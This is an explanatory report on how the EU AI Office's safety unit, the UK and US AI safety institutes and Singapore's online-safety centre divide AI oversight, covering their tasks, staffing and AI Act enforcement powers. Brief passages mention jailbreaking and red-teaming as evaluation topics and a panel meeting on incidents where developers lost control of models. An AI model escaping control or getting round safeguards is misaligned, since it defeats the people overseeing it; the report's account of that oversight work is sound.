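# The European AI Office's safety unit, AI safety institutes and online-safety research centres: how jurisdictions divide AI oversight

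## What AI oversight bodies do, and the three kinds compared here

Public authorities oversee AI by finding out what it can do and holding the companies that build it to some standard of care. Most of the public bodies that oversee the most advanced AI date from late 2023 or later, and governments have designed them differently. The European Union put its AI safety specialists in a unit of the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that carries out and enforces the EU's AI Act for general-purpose AI models. The United Kingdom and the United States set up institutes that test models but cannot fine anyone. Singapore has both an AI safety institute and a research centre for online safety, whose staff build tools against harmful content such as scam videos.

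All of these bodies are described with the word "safety", but it is a poor guide to what their staff do, so it is more useful to compare them by their tasks.

### Models, providers and evaluations

A general-purpose AI model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of data and can do many different things, such as translating a contract or writing software. Companies build products on these models. OpenAI, for example, runs ChatGPT on models that it also sells to other firms for use in their own products. EU law distinguishes between models and the systems built on them. The AI Act's definitions, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, describe a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" and that others can integrate into many applications. A general-purpose AI system is a system built on such a model. The provider is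 the company, public body or person that develops the model and puts it on the market, whether for money or for free. The definition of a model excludes those used only for research or prototyping before they are marketed.

An evaluation is a structured test of a model. Testers set it tasks, record what it does and score the results, and they may also try to break its safeguards. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) lists the questions British government testers were asking at the time. They wanted to know whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack, whether it had expert knowledge of chemistry and biology that could be used for harm, whether it could act on its own over many steps in ways that people would struggle to control, and whether users could get round its safeguards, which is known as "jailbreaking". The testers had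 examined publicly available models on these questions in April 2024, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). The scores are evidence for a separate decision, which may be made by a different body, about how much dangerous ability is too much and whether the company must do anything about it.

### Five tasks

*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, draws a comparison with road safety. Staff of the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash cars with dummies inside into walls. Government researchers then analyse the data, share it with the public and prescribe national standards. In AI, governments have often split this work between bodies, so it helps to consider research, testing, standard-setting, rule-making and enforcement separately.

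Research produces new knowledge, including how to test AI systems. For example, the UK institute works on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a given AI system is safe in a given setting. Testing applies such methods to a particular model. It depends on access to the model, which a company may grant by agreement or be required by law to give.

Standard-setting means agreeing on how things should be done. Araujo and colleagues describe two stages. Experts first identify good practice and write guidelines, and organisations then turn the guidelines into something actionable and often enforceable. Bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization have long done this for other industries, usually slowly, because they consult widely. A standard is not binding by itself, but a law can make following it an easy way to comply. The EU planned its Code of Practice for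 general-purpose models to work this way. The code is voluntary, but a provider that does not adopt it has to show by other, more laborious means that it meets the AI Act's duties.

Rule-making creates the duties. Legislatures do most of it, though officials fill in much of the detail. For instance, under the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024), the AI Office helps prepare guidelines and the secondary legislation that the AI Act calls for. Enforcement comes next. Officials check whether a company has met its duties, demand documents, order corrections and, if necessary, impose a fine.

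Testing and enforcement can use the same test, but they differ in what happens afterwards. In the EU, an evaluation can form part of an investigation into a possible breach of the law. In the United States, the government tests models under agreements with the companies, and Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, describes the improvements that follow as voluntary.

### Three kinds of body

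A unit inside a regulator does its research and testing in an organisation that can also impose penalties. The EU's safety unit is one of six in the AI Office, which is part of the Commission's digital department. The Commission's *European AI Office* page lists the Commission's powers, which include evaluating models, requesting information and measures from providers, and applying sanctions. TechRepublic's *What is the EU's AI Office?* assigns investigations and sanctions to a neighbouring unit, Regulation and Compliance, rather than the safety unit. This division matters little to a provider, because every reference to the AI Office in the AI Act legally means the Commission.

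A dedicated institute is a public body that a government sets up to test advanced AI and study its risks, usually without power to punish. Araujo and colleagues took the British, American and Japanese institutes as the model. All three were part of government, employed mainly technical staff, focused on the safety of advanced AI rather than AI policy as a whole, and had no regulatory powers. Araujo and colleagues saw advantages in the lack of regulatory powers, because a body that doesn't impose fines can stay small and expert, and can avoid some of the politics and the procedures a regulator must follow to be fair.

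An online-safety research centre is a public research body that studies harmful online content and builds tools against it. Singapore's is the Centre for Advanced Technologies in Online Safety (CATOS). In *Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the Online Trust and Safety Forum*, Teo (2024), the minister who launched the centre, said its mission was to develop technology to prevent, detect and mitigate online harms, and that it had S$50 million in government funding over five years. By then, its researchers had built software that detects hate speech and intense emotions such as fear and anger in social media posts. They also planned to help CheckMate, a volunteer service that checks dubious WhatsApp messages people forward to it, handle more messages and check them faster.

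CATOS is not an online-safety regulator, because it does not enforce legal duties on platforms, search engines and similar services. In Singapore such duties come from statutes, among them a 2019 act against online falsehoods and a 2022 act on harmful content on services such as social media. In the EU, the Commission can supervise and enforce compliance with the Digital Services Act (DSA), which sets duties for online platforms and search engines. The Commission therefore regulates both AI and online safety, and its 2024 decision requires the AI Office to coordinate the two kinds of enforcement when an AI system falls under both the AI Act and the DSA.

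### AI safety and online safety

AI safety, as these institutes adopted the term, concerns what a model can do or cause, while online safety concerns what people encounter when they use a service.

An AI model that can talk an untrained person through making a biological weapon is dangerous as soon as that person has access to it, with or without social media. Testers can look for this danger by questioning the model. A teenager whose classmates torment her in a group chat faces a different kind of harm. It need not involve AI, and no test of a model would reveal it, but a reporting button, a moderator or a duty on the company that runs the chat might help. Harm of this second kind is common. In a poll that Singapore's government ran in 2023, about two-thirds of users said they had come across harmful content online, most often cyberbullying (29%) and sexual content (28%).

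Deepfake scams concern both AI safety and online safety. The AI Act roughly defines a deepfake as AI-made or AI-altered image, audio or video that resembles real people or events and would pass as authentic. Teo described videos in which Singapore's political leaders appear to recommend investment schemes with guaranteed returns, and said that scammers had used her image too. Scammers need a model to make such a video and a platform to spread it. An AI tester would check whether the model refuses to imitate a minister, while an online-safety regulator would check how quickly the platform takes the video down. People can still be scammed even when either does its job well, because scammers can switch to a model with weaker safeguards, and a platform's moderators see a video only after it is posted.

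The two fields also overlap in the official texts. The AI Act uses "systemic risk" for the large-scale dangers of the most capable models, which include serious effects on public health and security as well as on fundamental rights and "the society as a whole". The DSA uses the same term for a different set of risks, those from very large online services.

### From Bletchley to Seoul

Governments adopted the narrower idea of AI safety at the first AI Safety Summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the EU agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. They acknowledged many concerns, including bias, privacy and deceptive content, but singled out "frontier" AI, meaning models that match or exceed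 the most advanced of the day. They were worried about deliberate misuse and loss of control of these models, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about the risk that the models might amplify disinformation. They also said that companies developing the most powerful systems have a particularly strong responsibility for safety, to be met partly through evaluations.

The first institutes appeared around the same summit. Britain's had started in April 2023 as a Foundation Model Taskforce with an initial £100 million. The government renamed it in September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, and ministers told the UK Parliament it was the world's first. The United States announced its own that month, and Japan followed in February 2024. The Commission's decision creating the AI Office also took effect that February, so the office is about as old as the institutes.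 But it grew out of the AI Act, which the Commission had proposed in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release.

On 21 May 2024, at a second AI summit, held in Seoul, ten countries and the EU agreed to link their institutions in an international network. In the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024), they commended public institutions that do safety research, test AI or develop guidance. That description does not include rule-making or enforcement. In their main declaration, the leaders also mentioned "supervisory bodies", but listed them separately from safety institutes and research programmes. The EU could still join the network with its AI Office, which is a supervisor but also does the work of a safety institute.

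### How the 2024 picture has aged

Araujo and colleagues wrote in October 2024, less than a year after Bletchley, and called their account a simplified snapshot, but parts of it are still accurate. The American body has no more power over companies than it had then, and its allocation is still $10 million a year. It works through voluntary agreements and standards, according to the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page of its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

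The institutes no longer share a safety mission. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The US AI Safety Institute first became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to SSTI, which follows American innovation policy. It took its present name after President Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to replace "AI" with "super intelligence". Giella (2026) describes the order in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. The centre's duties now include assessing rival countries' systems and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". Its purpose has changed more than its testing, which still concentrates on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

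The lack of regulatory power has not kept politics away, though Araujo and colleagues had hoped it would. A body that cannot issue fines can still produce findings that a government or a company would like to soften. The American centre lost one director within days of his appointment in April 2026 and the next within months, and two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

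In 2024 only Britain had published substantial work on concrete evaluations. By May 2026 the American centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and NIST had announced new agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. But the centre then stopped publishing its reports, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. The 2024 judgement is therefore out of date about the amount of testing, but partly true again about what outsiders can read.

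The network soon expanded beyond high-income countries, which Araujo and colleagues had observed were the only ones with institutes. Kenya was among the nine countries that, with the EU, were members before the first meeting in November 2024, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS. Araujo and colleagues also overstated the AI Office's role when they wrote that it regulates the whole AI market in the EU. Even then, the Commission's decision founding the office had left national authorities' powers over AI systems intact and given the office a supporting role on prohibited and high-risk uses. The office's own investigations concern general-purpose models and the systems built on them.

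The table sorts the bodies by task. A dash marks a task missing from the descriptions of the body cited above.

| Body | Research | Testing | Standard-setting | Rule-making | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Office, including the safety unit | Develops test methods and benchmarks | Evaluates general-purpose models | Prepares requests for standards; helps draw up codes of practice | Helps draft guidelines and secondary legislation | Investigates; the Commission can impose sanctions |
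| UK: AI Security Institute | Yes | Yes | Contributes test methods and tools | – | – |
| US: CAISSI | Yes, with industry | Yes, by voluntary agreement | Helps industry develop voluntary standards | – | – |
| Singapore: Digital Trust Centre (the AI safety institute) | Trust technologies, such as secure data sharing | Develops ways to judge whether systems are trustworthy | – | – | – |
| Singapore: CATOS (online safety) | Tools against online harms | Trials of detection tools, not of AI models | – | – | – |

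## The AI Office's safety unit: its place in the Commission, tasks and staff

The AI Office is part of the European Commission's Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG CONNECT), the department for digital policy, and is not a separate agency. The Commission created it by a decision of 24 January 2024. Its staff work to the department's annual management plan and follow the Commission's internal procedures. According to a footnote in the decision, the office is not a "European Office", which is a term in the EU's financial rules for a different kind of body.

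The office's status affects who takes decisions and where its funding comes from. Its staff collect complaints, evaluate models and prepare cases, but the Commission adopts any decision against a company. The Commission staffed the office with officials who already worked in DG CONNECT and pays contract staff from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology. The AI part of that programme covers the office's operating costs.

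The Commission set up the office to start preparing to enforce the AI Act, on which EU legislators had reached a political agreement on 8 December 2023 but which they had not yet adopted. The Commission also gave the office a second mission, to speed up the development and use of trustworthy AI in Europe, and most of the office's units work on this.

### Six units and two advisers

The Commission announced the office's structure on 29 May 2024. Euronews (2024) described it as a restructuring of an existing AI unit into five departments under Lucilla Sioli, an EU official since 1997. There are now six units. BABL AI's *European Commission Establishes AI Office to Lead in Safe and Trustworthy AI* sets out the plans for three of them:

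- Excellence in AI and Robotics funds research and coordinates GenAI4EU, a programme for new applications of generative AI.
- AI for Societal Good works on uses such as weather modelling and cancer diagnosis.
- AI Innovation and Policy Coordination oversees the EU's AI strategy, follows investment and supports regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can try out AI systems under supervision.

The AI in Health and Life Science unit was added later. The remaining two units are AI Safety (A3 within DG CONNECT) and Regulation and Compliance (A2). When the Commission advertised jobs in these two units in July 2026, it called them the office's enforcement team. Outside the units, a lead scientific adviser and an adviser for international affairs assist the head of the office.

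### Safety and compliance

The safety unit works on the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, especially the most capable ones. In *European Union, AI Office*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours describes the unit's aim as preventing large-scale risks from the most advanced models and systems. Under the Act, providers of these models must assess and reduce such risks, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers, and secure the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft. The unit's staff must be able to judge whether a provider has done this well. They also help draft legislation, cooperate with other countries and brief EU governments on AI's progress and risks.

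Regulation and Compliance handles the legal side of enforcement, including investigations and sanctions. Suppose a provider reports that its new model cannot help anyone make a nerve agent. The safety unit's specialists would work out how to test this claim, run the tests and examine the safeguards. Lawyers would then decide whether any weakness breaches the Act and build a case that would stand up in court.

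In practice the line between the safety and compliance units is less sharp. They seem to divide the work by expertise but share cases. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) is a single call for both units, and the Commission will place people according to their strengths. The technology specialists it seeks will build benchmarks and evaluate models, but they will also investigate possible infringements in case teams with lawyers. The compliance unit does not consist only of lawyers either, since the European Commission (2025) advertised information technology jobs there. 80,000 Hours also counts enforcement among the safety unit's tasks.

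### Eighteen months without a head

The safety unit hired its first researchers before it had a head. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, an article from autumn 2025, names Jan Brauner, a researcher from the University of Oxford and the think tank RAND, as its first staff member. Other recruits included Simon Möller, previously at Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz, who had worked at the British institute. The Commission recruited 27 technology specialists for the office as a whole in two rounds, in March and July 2024.

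By June 2024 the Commission had filled all of the office's leading posts except head of AI Safety and scientific adviser, according to Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission's AI Office* (2024). Nobody expected an announcement on either appointment before the summer. Kilian Gross, who had previously coordinated AI policy at DG CONNECT, took over the regulatory unit.

Matthieu Delescluse became head of the safety unit in December 2025. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*, reported that he had two decades of experience in digital policy and that the post had been vacant since the office was set up. By then, the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models had applied for more than four months and the Code of Practice was finished, so the unit had done much of its early work without a permanent head.

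The search for a scientific adviser took even longer. The Commission advertised the post at the end of 2024. The adviser was to lead the office's scientific approach to general-purpose AI and focus on testing and evaluating models, working closely with the safety unit. By May 2025 the Commission had received dozens of applications but had not chosen anyone (Kroet, 2025, *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI*). In *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, Petropoulos and Reddel urged the Commission not to fill the post with an insider. They thought that few officials would have the credentials, and that the office would struggle to attract other scientists without a well-qualified one at the top.

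The Commission eventually chose an outsider, Alessandro Abate, an Italian professor at Oxford who works on methods for verifying that a system, such as a self-driving vehicle, will behave as intended even when chance affects what happens. The University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office* is undated, but he probably became adviser in the second half of 2026, about two years after the office opened. Bertuzzi found the post still vacant on 19 December 2025, and on 1 June 2026 the Commission appointed Abate to its panel of independent experts, which suggests he was not yet on its staff. Oxford also linked his appointment as adviser to the start of enforcement, and the Commission's main enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026.

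### How many people work there

Published staff numbers vary, partly because some cover the whole office and others only the safety unit. Two different figures for the unit itself appeared in 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, told a member of the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the safety unit. Most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Pisonero Hernández reported her reply in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. At the end of July, Stan (2026) gave a lower figure for the unit in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

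| Date | Whole office | Safety unit | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 140 planned, about 80 of them still to recruit | – | Euronews |
| May 2025 | 100, with 140 planned by the end of the year | – | Kroet |
| Autumn 2025 | More than 125, with 35 more planned by the end of the year | – | Transformer |
| Spring 2026 | More than 125 | – | European Commission |
| Mid-2026, before August | More than 140 | Over 40 | Pisonero Hernández |
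| 28 July 2026 | – | 36 | Stan |

The figures for the whole office, "more than 125" and "more than 140", are compatible because both are minimums. The Commission's web page mentions a political agreement of 7 May 2026, so it was edited on or after that date, but its figure of "more than 125" was already in use in autumn 2025 and may be out of date. The office reached the size planned at its launch about two years later.

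The lower of the two figures for the safety unit is probably the later one, so growth doesn't explain the difference. Some people may have left, or the counts may cover different groups, for example if only one includes assistants or temporary staff. A reasonable estimate for mid-2026 is about 40 people, less than a third of the office.

*EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026) reported on 31 July 2026 that the office was expanding by 38 people, who would begin monitoring AI companies. These may be the jobs that the Commission was advertising for 2027, since the numbers are close, but McNeil presented the new team as ready to start. Adding the 38 people to the safety unit's 36 or 40 would give a misleading total.

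### Pay, procedure and nationality

Transformer found that pay was one of three main obstacles to hiring. Recent advertisements had offered the equivalent of $55,000 to $120,000 a year, on which EU staff pay little tax. That is a good salary in most sectors, but technical staff at the leading AI companies can easily earn more than a million dollars. The Commission's rigid pay scales leave little room to bargain, whereas the UK's institute has been able to pay above normal civil service rates.

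Hiring also took several months, and Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, said some candidates took other jobs while they waited. At least two members of the office moved to the UK's institute in 2025.

Nationality further limits the number of candidates. According to Transformer, Commission staff must be EU citizens, and there is political pressure to balance the 27 nationalities, though probably no formal rule. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, said that few Europeans have the right expertise and that many of them move to the United States or prefer cities such as London and Paris to Brussels.

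The citizenship rule has exceptions. In 2023 the Commission appointed an American, Fiona Scott Morton, as chief economist, a post with influence over penalties for large technology companies. The Commission said EU rules allowed institutions to employ non-EU staff under certain conditions. She withdrew after a backlash that included criticism from France's president. Kroet recalled the affair when the Commission said it would prefer a European as scientific adviser. Politics may therefore restrict the choice for senior posts even where the law allows an exception.

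In a July 2026 recruitment call, the Commission's DG CONNECT said it expects to offer about 40 contract jobs during 2027, shared between the AI Office's safety and compliance units. Applicants must be EU citizens and know two EU languages. They fill in a form and register separately in the EU's recruitment database. The Commission may invite those who best match a vacancy to a computer-based multiple-choice test or an interview, but neither guarantees a job. The first contract lasts one year, and extensions can bring the total to six years.

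The call is more flexible about experience. Lawyers need at least two years of relevant work, or three if they have only a bachelor's degree, but the call lists no minimum for technology specialists, who can come from fields including chip infrastructure, social science and forecasting. All the jobs depend on the 2027 budget and the EU's long-term budget for 2028–2034, and the Commission can postpone or stop recruitment. Even if the Commission fills every post, the safety unit will remain far smaller than eight think tanks want. In an open letter reported in AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), they asked for an increase from 36 to 160 people by 2030.

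### The scientific panel

Because it has so few staff, the AI Office relies on outsiders for part of its expertise. Under Article 68 of the AI Act, the Commission appoints a scientific panel of independent experts to advise the office and national authorities. The Commission set the panel's size at 60 when it invited applications (European Commission, 2025). It appointed the members on 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026), two months before the main enforcement powers began.

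Members serve renewable 24-month terms in a personal capacity. They sign a confidentiality declaration, and the European Commission publishes their declarations of interest. The best-known member is Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh is the chair and Nicolas Moës is the vice-chair.

The panel partly makes up for the nationality rule, because its members do not have to be EU citizens. The Commission allowed at most three members from any one country, and it lists 13 of the 60 as nationals of non-EU countries, including the United States, China and the United Kingdom. These 13 can advise the office, although most of them could not easily join its staff.

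Panel members can alert the AI Office to systemic risks, which gives the office a source of warnings besides the companies, whose reports may be late or incomplete. The 2024 decision makes responding to these alerts part of the office's work, but the Commission still has to decide what to do about each one. The panel also advises on how to evaluate models and which ones to classify as posing systemic risk, which brings extra duties for their providers.

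The panel has already contributed to enforcement, though its own research is at an early stage. On 9 October 2026 it held a special meeting about incidents in which developers had lost control of models. Members also discussed how well people can still monitor what models do, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. They then suggested questions for the office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, dated 25 November, the panel had begun to define its first projects, on evaluations and on specific risks such as cyberattacks and manipulation.

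### The Joint Research Centre

The Commission also has scientists outside DG CONNECT, in its Joint Research Centre (JRC). Under the founding decision, the AI Office works on testing general-purpose models with the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, which the JRC hosts.

The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre (JRC) have also done research together. The JRC's *New paper in Science* (2026) announced a joint article on how evaluations can provide meaningful information about risks without overburdening companies. The safety unit faces this problem in practice, since a short test may miss a dangerous ability, a longer one takes more of the provider's time and money, and the Act does not settle how much testing is enough. The article grew out of a workshop that the AI Office held in April 2025. The European Commission lists nine authors from the office, including Brauner and Grosse-Holz,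 and two from the JRC. They wrote in a personal capacity, so the article is not official policy.

Not all of the JRC's work on models should count as capacity for the safety unit, because some of it has a different purpose. In October 2026, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models* that the JRC and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, were testing Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, alongside American and European models. In its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the European Commission had asked the same two bodies to build a platform for testing how well AI can defend computer systems, for example by finding and repairing flaws. The Commission said the platform was not meant for checking compliance with the AI Act, which requires different skills.

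### Contracted evaluators

The office also buys evaluation work. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for technical assistance on AI safety, divided into six lots. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* put the total value at €9,080,000, while licitatia.ro's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a Romanian listing of the July tender notice, gives an estimate of €9,330,000. Both figures average about €1.5 million per lot, but they date from before the Commission chose the contractors, so the signed contracts may be worth a different amount.

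The European Commission's notice has the same title as the law, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Five of its six lots each cover one type of risk, and the sixth covers tools for all of these risks.

| Lot | Subject | Contractors named so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks | FAR.AI, SecureBio and SaferAI |
| 2 | Cyberattacks | – |
| 3 | Loss of control | – |
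| 4 | Harmful manipulation | FAR.AI, as a subcontractor |
| 5 | Sociotechnical risks | Technopolis Group, with partners |
| 6 | Software and methods for testing AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps | – |

The contractors for the five risk lots begin with workshops where they and the office's staff describe how a harm could occur. They might consider at which stages a model could help an untrained person grow a dangerous virus. They then set thresholds for the risk and design tests to measure it. The Commission will keep some of these tests private, which makes it harder for providers to prepare their models for them. The office can also order more demanding work, such as red-teaming, in which testers attack a model's safeguards, and uplift studies, which measure how much better people do a dangerous task with the model's help than without it.

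FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, leads the work on CBRN risks. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (FAR.AI Staff, 2026) states that the group will work with the office for three years, assessing leading models and developing benchmarks. SecureBio, which provides expertise on biological threats, already had a contract for similar evaluations with the US centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (SecureBio, 2026). The EU and the United States thus draw on the same specialists. Technopolis Group, a consultancy that had helped the office prepare the Code of Practice, is developing the evaluations of sociotechnical risks.

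The Commission also wants more evaluators to be based in Europe. Under the Code of Practice, providers of the most capable models must involve qualified independent evaluators and give the AI Office any reports they produce. In its July 2026 action plan, the Commission noted that most leading organisations that test models for companies before release are outside the EU. It plans to propose criteria for such evaluators and to support a new EU evaluation capacity in 2027. This capacity must cover cybersecurity, and its findings would inform the AI Office. Providers could also use it to help them comply with the AI Act, but it would not certify that a model complies.

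## What the AI Office can require of model developers, and how it has used its powers

The EU's AI Act (*Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, 2024) puts some duties on every provider of a general-purpose model and further duties on providers of the most capable ones, so a company has to work out which group its model belongs to. For example, a company might train a language model with 400 billion parameters (weights) on 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) and plan to sell access to it in the EU.

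### How the Act classifies a model

The imaginary model can write, translate and program, and other firms can build products on it, so it clearly fits the Act's definition of a general-purpose model. Narrower models are harder to classify because the definition sets no numerical threshold. The Commission adopted guidelines on 18 July 2025, soon after the Code of Practice appeared (DLA Piper, 2025). Under these guidelines, a model probably counts as general-purpose if its developer used more than 10²³ operations (single additions or multiplications) to train it and it can generate text, speech, images or video. A model that only transcribes speech would not count even above that threshold, because it does only one thing.

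The line for systemic risk is a hundred times higher. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model belongs in this category if it has "high impact capabilities". The Act presumes that it does when the computation used for its training adds up to more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers can estimate the total in advance with a common rule of thumb: training takes about six operations per parameter per token, two to compute the model's prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. For the imaginary model this gives

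6 × (4 × 10¹¹ parameters) × (1.5 × 10¹³ tokens) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations,

which is 3.6 times the threshold. A model with 70 billion parameters, trained on the same text, would need about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations and stay below it. But the Act counts cumulative computation, so the smaller model would cross the line if its developer later trained it for another 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimated that training a model at the threshold cost tens of millions of euros. Only a handful of companies were doing it then. Computation is a rough measure of danger because developers can get the same abilities from less of it as training methods improve. A new model below the threshold may therefore be more capable than an old one above it.

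The Act gives the Commission some room to correct for this by changing the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel. The criteria for designation, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, include the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. A provider whose model meets the threshold can argue that the model's particular characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk, but the provider must still notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. The imaginary company can do the calculation before it starts training, so it would have to notify the Commission long before release.

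### What the provider has to do

Article 53 applies to all providers of general-purpose models. They must document how they trained and tested the model, give the firms that build on it the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A provider that releases its weights under a free and open licence is exempt from the first two duties, unless the model carries systemic risk. Article 54 also requires providers based outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU.

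The imaginary company must also comply with Article 55. It must evaluate its model with state-of-the-art methods, which includes attacking the model's safeguards and recording the results. It must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay", and protect the model and the computers it runs on from intruders.

These are duties of care, and the Act sets no fixed limits, such as how much help a model may give with making a nerve agent. Unlike a drug manufacturer, the company does not need a permit to release its product. It decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and the AI Office can dispute that judgement.

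The safety and security chapter of the July 2025 Code of Practice makes these duties more concrete. Within four weeks of notifying the Commission, a company that signs it writes a framework covering all its models with systemic risk. The framework sets out levels of dangerous ability, the safeguards the company will have in place at each level, and who in the company is responsible. It must always cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

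Before putting a model on the market, the company sends the AI Office a model report, which applies the framework to that model. The report sets out what the evaluations found, which safeguards the company chose, and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. For example, if the framework requires certain safeguards for a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen, the report has to show whether the model has that capability and whether the safeguards withstood attacks.

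Incident reports have deadlines, which run from the moment the company learns that its model was involved:

| Incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The company then sends updates until it has resolved the matter, followed by a final report.

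*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code, and that Meta is the best-known company that did not. Under the guidelines, signatories can expect more trust from the Commission, while other providers can expect more requests for information. Signing doesn't prove that a company keeps its commitments. Much of the evidence comes from the provider itself, so some critics want the EU to verify more of it.

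### From a request for documents to a fine

The AI Office usually starts with "technical compliance dialogues", which its staff have held with providers since August 2025. The European Commission still calls these dialogues its first tool of choice now that it has formal powers, which are for cases that dialogue does not resolve.

| Article | Power | Who acts | Known use by 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
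| 91 | Request documents and information | Commission | Several requests since August |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and obtain access to it | The AI Office evaluates; the Commission requests access and can appoint experts | None |
| 93 | Request safeguards, or the restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model | Commission, sometimes after a dialogue between the AI Office and the provider | None |
| 101 | Impose a fine | Commission | None |

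Every binding decision belongs to the Commission, not the safety unit.

A request under Article 91 must state its legal basis and purpose, what the provider has to supply, and the deadline. If the replies are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, especially after an alert from the scientific panel.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, allows evaluators access to the model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, up to everything the provider's own employees can use. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do, which helps keep the tests private.

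The Commission may appoint outside experts for this work, including members of the scientific panel. It has to consider whether they have had contracts with the provider or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. This sensible precaution could narrow the choice considerably, since experienced evaluators often work for the companies. Christoph warned that very few independent evaluators are qualified to assess the most advanced models in any case.

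If the Commission finds a problem, it can request corrective measures. The European Commission's *Article 93* page lists three kinds: steps to comply with the general duties, safeguards against a systemic risk, and restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model. The Commission can request the safeguards only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. Before the Commission requests a measure, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers commitments in that dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and end the matter, much as it does in competition cases.

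The effect of a recall would depend on how the company distributes its model. A company that runs the model on its own servers can cut off customers in the EU within hours. Once people have downloaded the weights, neither the company nor the Commission can get the copies back.

In an emergency, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. It can do this if it sees a risk of serious damage to health or safety and has initial evidence of an infringement.

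The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit therefore applies to providers with a turnover below €500 million. A provider with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Christoph put the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion.

The 3% limit in Article 101 applies when a company breaches its duties, refuses to carry out a requested measure, refuses access to a model, or fails to answer a request for information fully and accurately. In each case the Commission has to find that the company acted intentionally or negligently. Christoph also described a lower limit, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for companies that refuse information or access, but Article 101 contains no such limit.

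Before it can impose a fine, the Commission must open proceedings, send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The company can see the documents behind those findings and can challenge a fine before the Court of Justice of the European Union, which can cancel, lower or raise it. The Commission can request information and evaluate models before it opens proceedings, so a company may face months of questions without a formal case against it.

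### The first requests, August to December 2026

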